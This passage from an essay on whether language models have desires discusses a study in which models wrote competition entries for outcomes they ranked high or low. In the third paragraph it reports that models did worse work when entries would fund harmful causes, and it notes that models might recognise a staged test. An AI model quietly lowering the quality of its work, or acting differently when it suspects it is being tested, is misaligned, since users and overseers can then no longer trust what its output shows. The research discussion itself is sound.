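The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. They were told that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. In each pair of entries, one was written for an outcome the model had ranked high and the other for an outcome it had ranked low. Three other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcomes they were written for. The entries for the preferred outcomes won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the only difference between prompts was whether the model was urged to do its best, the entries written with that urging won 76.8 per cent of the time. The models could therefore do better work, but their stated preferences did not lead them to do it.

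As in an outcome devaluation experiment, only the value of the result changes. A rat with little training works less for a result it no longer values, but these models did equally well whatever was at stake. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the study, adds that even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives made no difference. One reader objected that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. The post's author replied that harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt did make the work worse, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. Another reader asked how people would behave in the same situation, which the study did not test. A professional translator, for example, might work equally carefully for a charity she loved and one she didn't care about.

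The results for harmful outcomes are the best sign in this study that consequences can matter to a model. Entries written to fund things like bioweapons research won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries with no stated purpose. The models may have been avoiding the outcome, or training may have given them a fixed response to certain words. Bennett's leopard test suggests that researchers could find out by describing a harmful purpose in innocent language, or a harmless one in alarming language.

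Zhou and Ackerman's result is better evidence than the correlations between motivation and performance, but it concerns only outcomes that the researchers attached to a task. It doesn't show whether a model wants to complete the task itself, just as the translator may not care about the charity but still want to get the translation right. To test this, researchers could give an agent a long task, withdraw or reverse the goal halfway through without mentioning any particular step, and see which remaining steps change. If the agent dropped exactly the steps that no longer served a purpose, including ones it had never had to drop in training, its representation of the goal would be controlling its behaviour. Butlin could still ask whether the agent wanted the goal or was more like the man with the radios.
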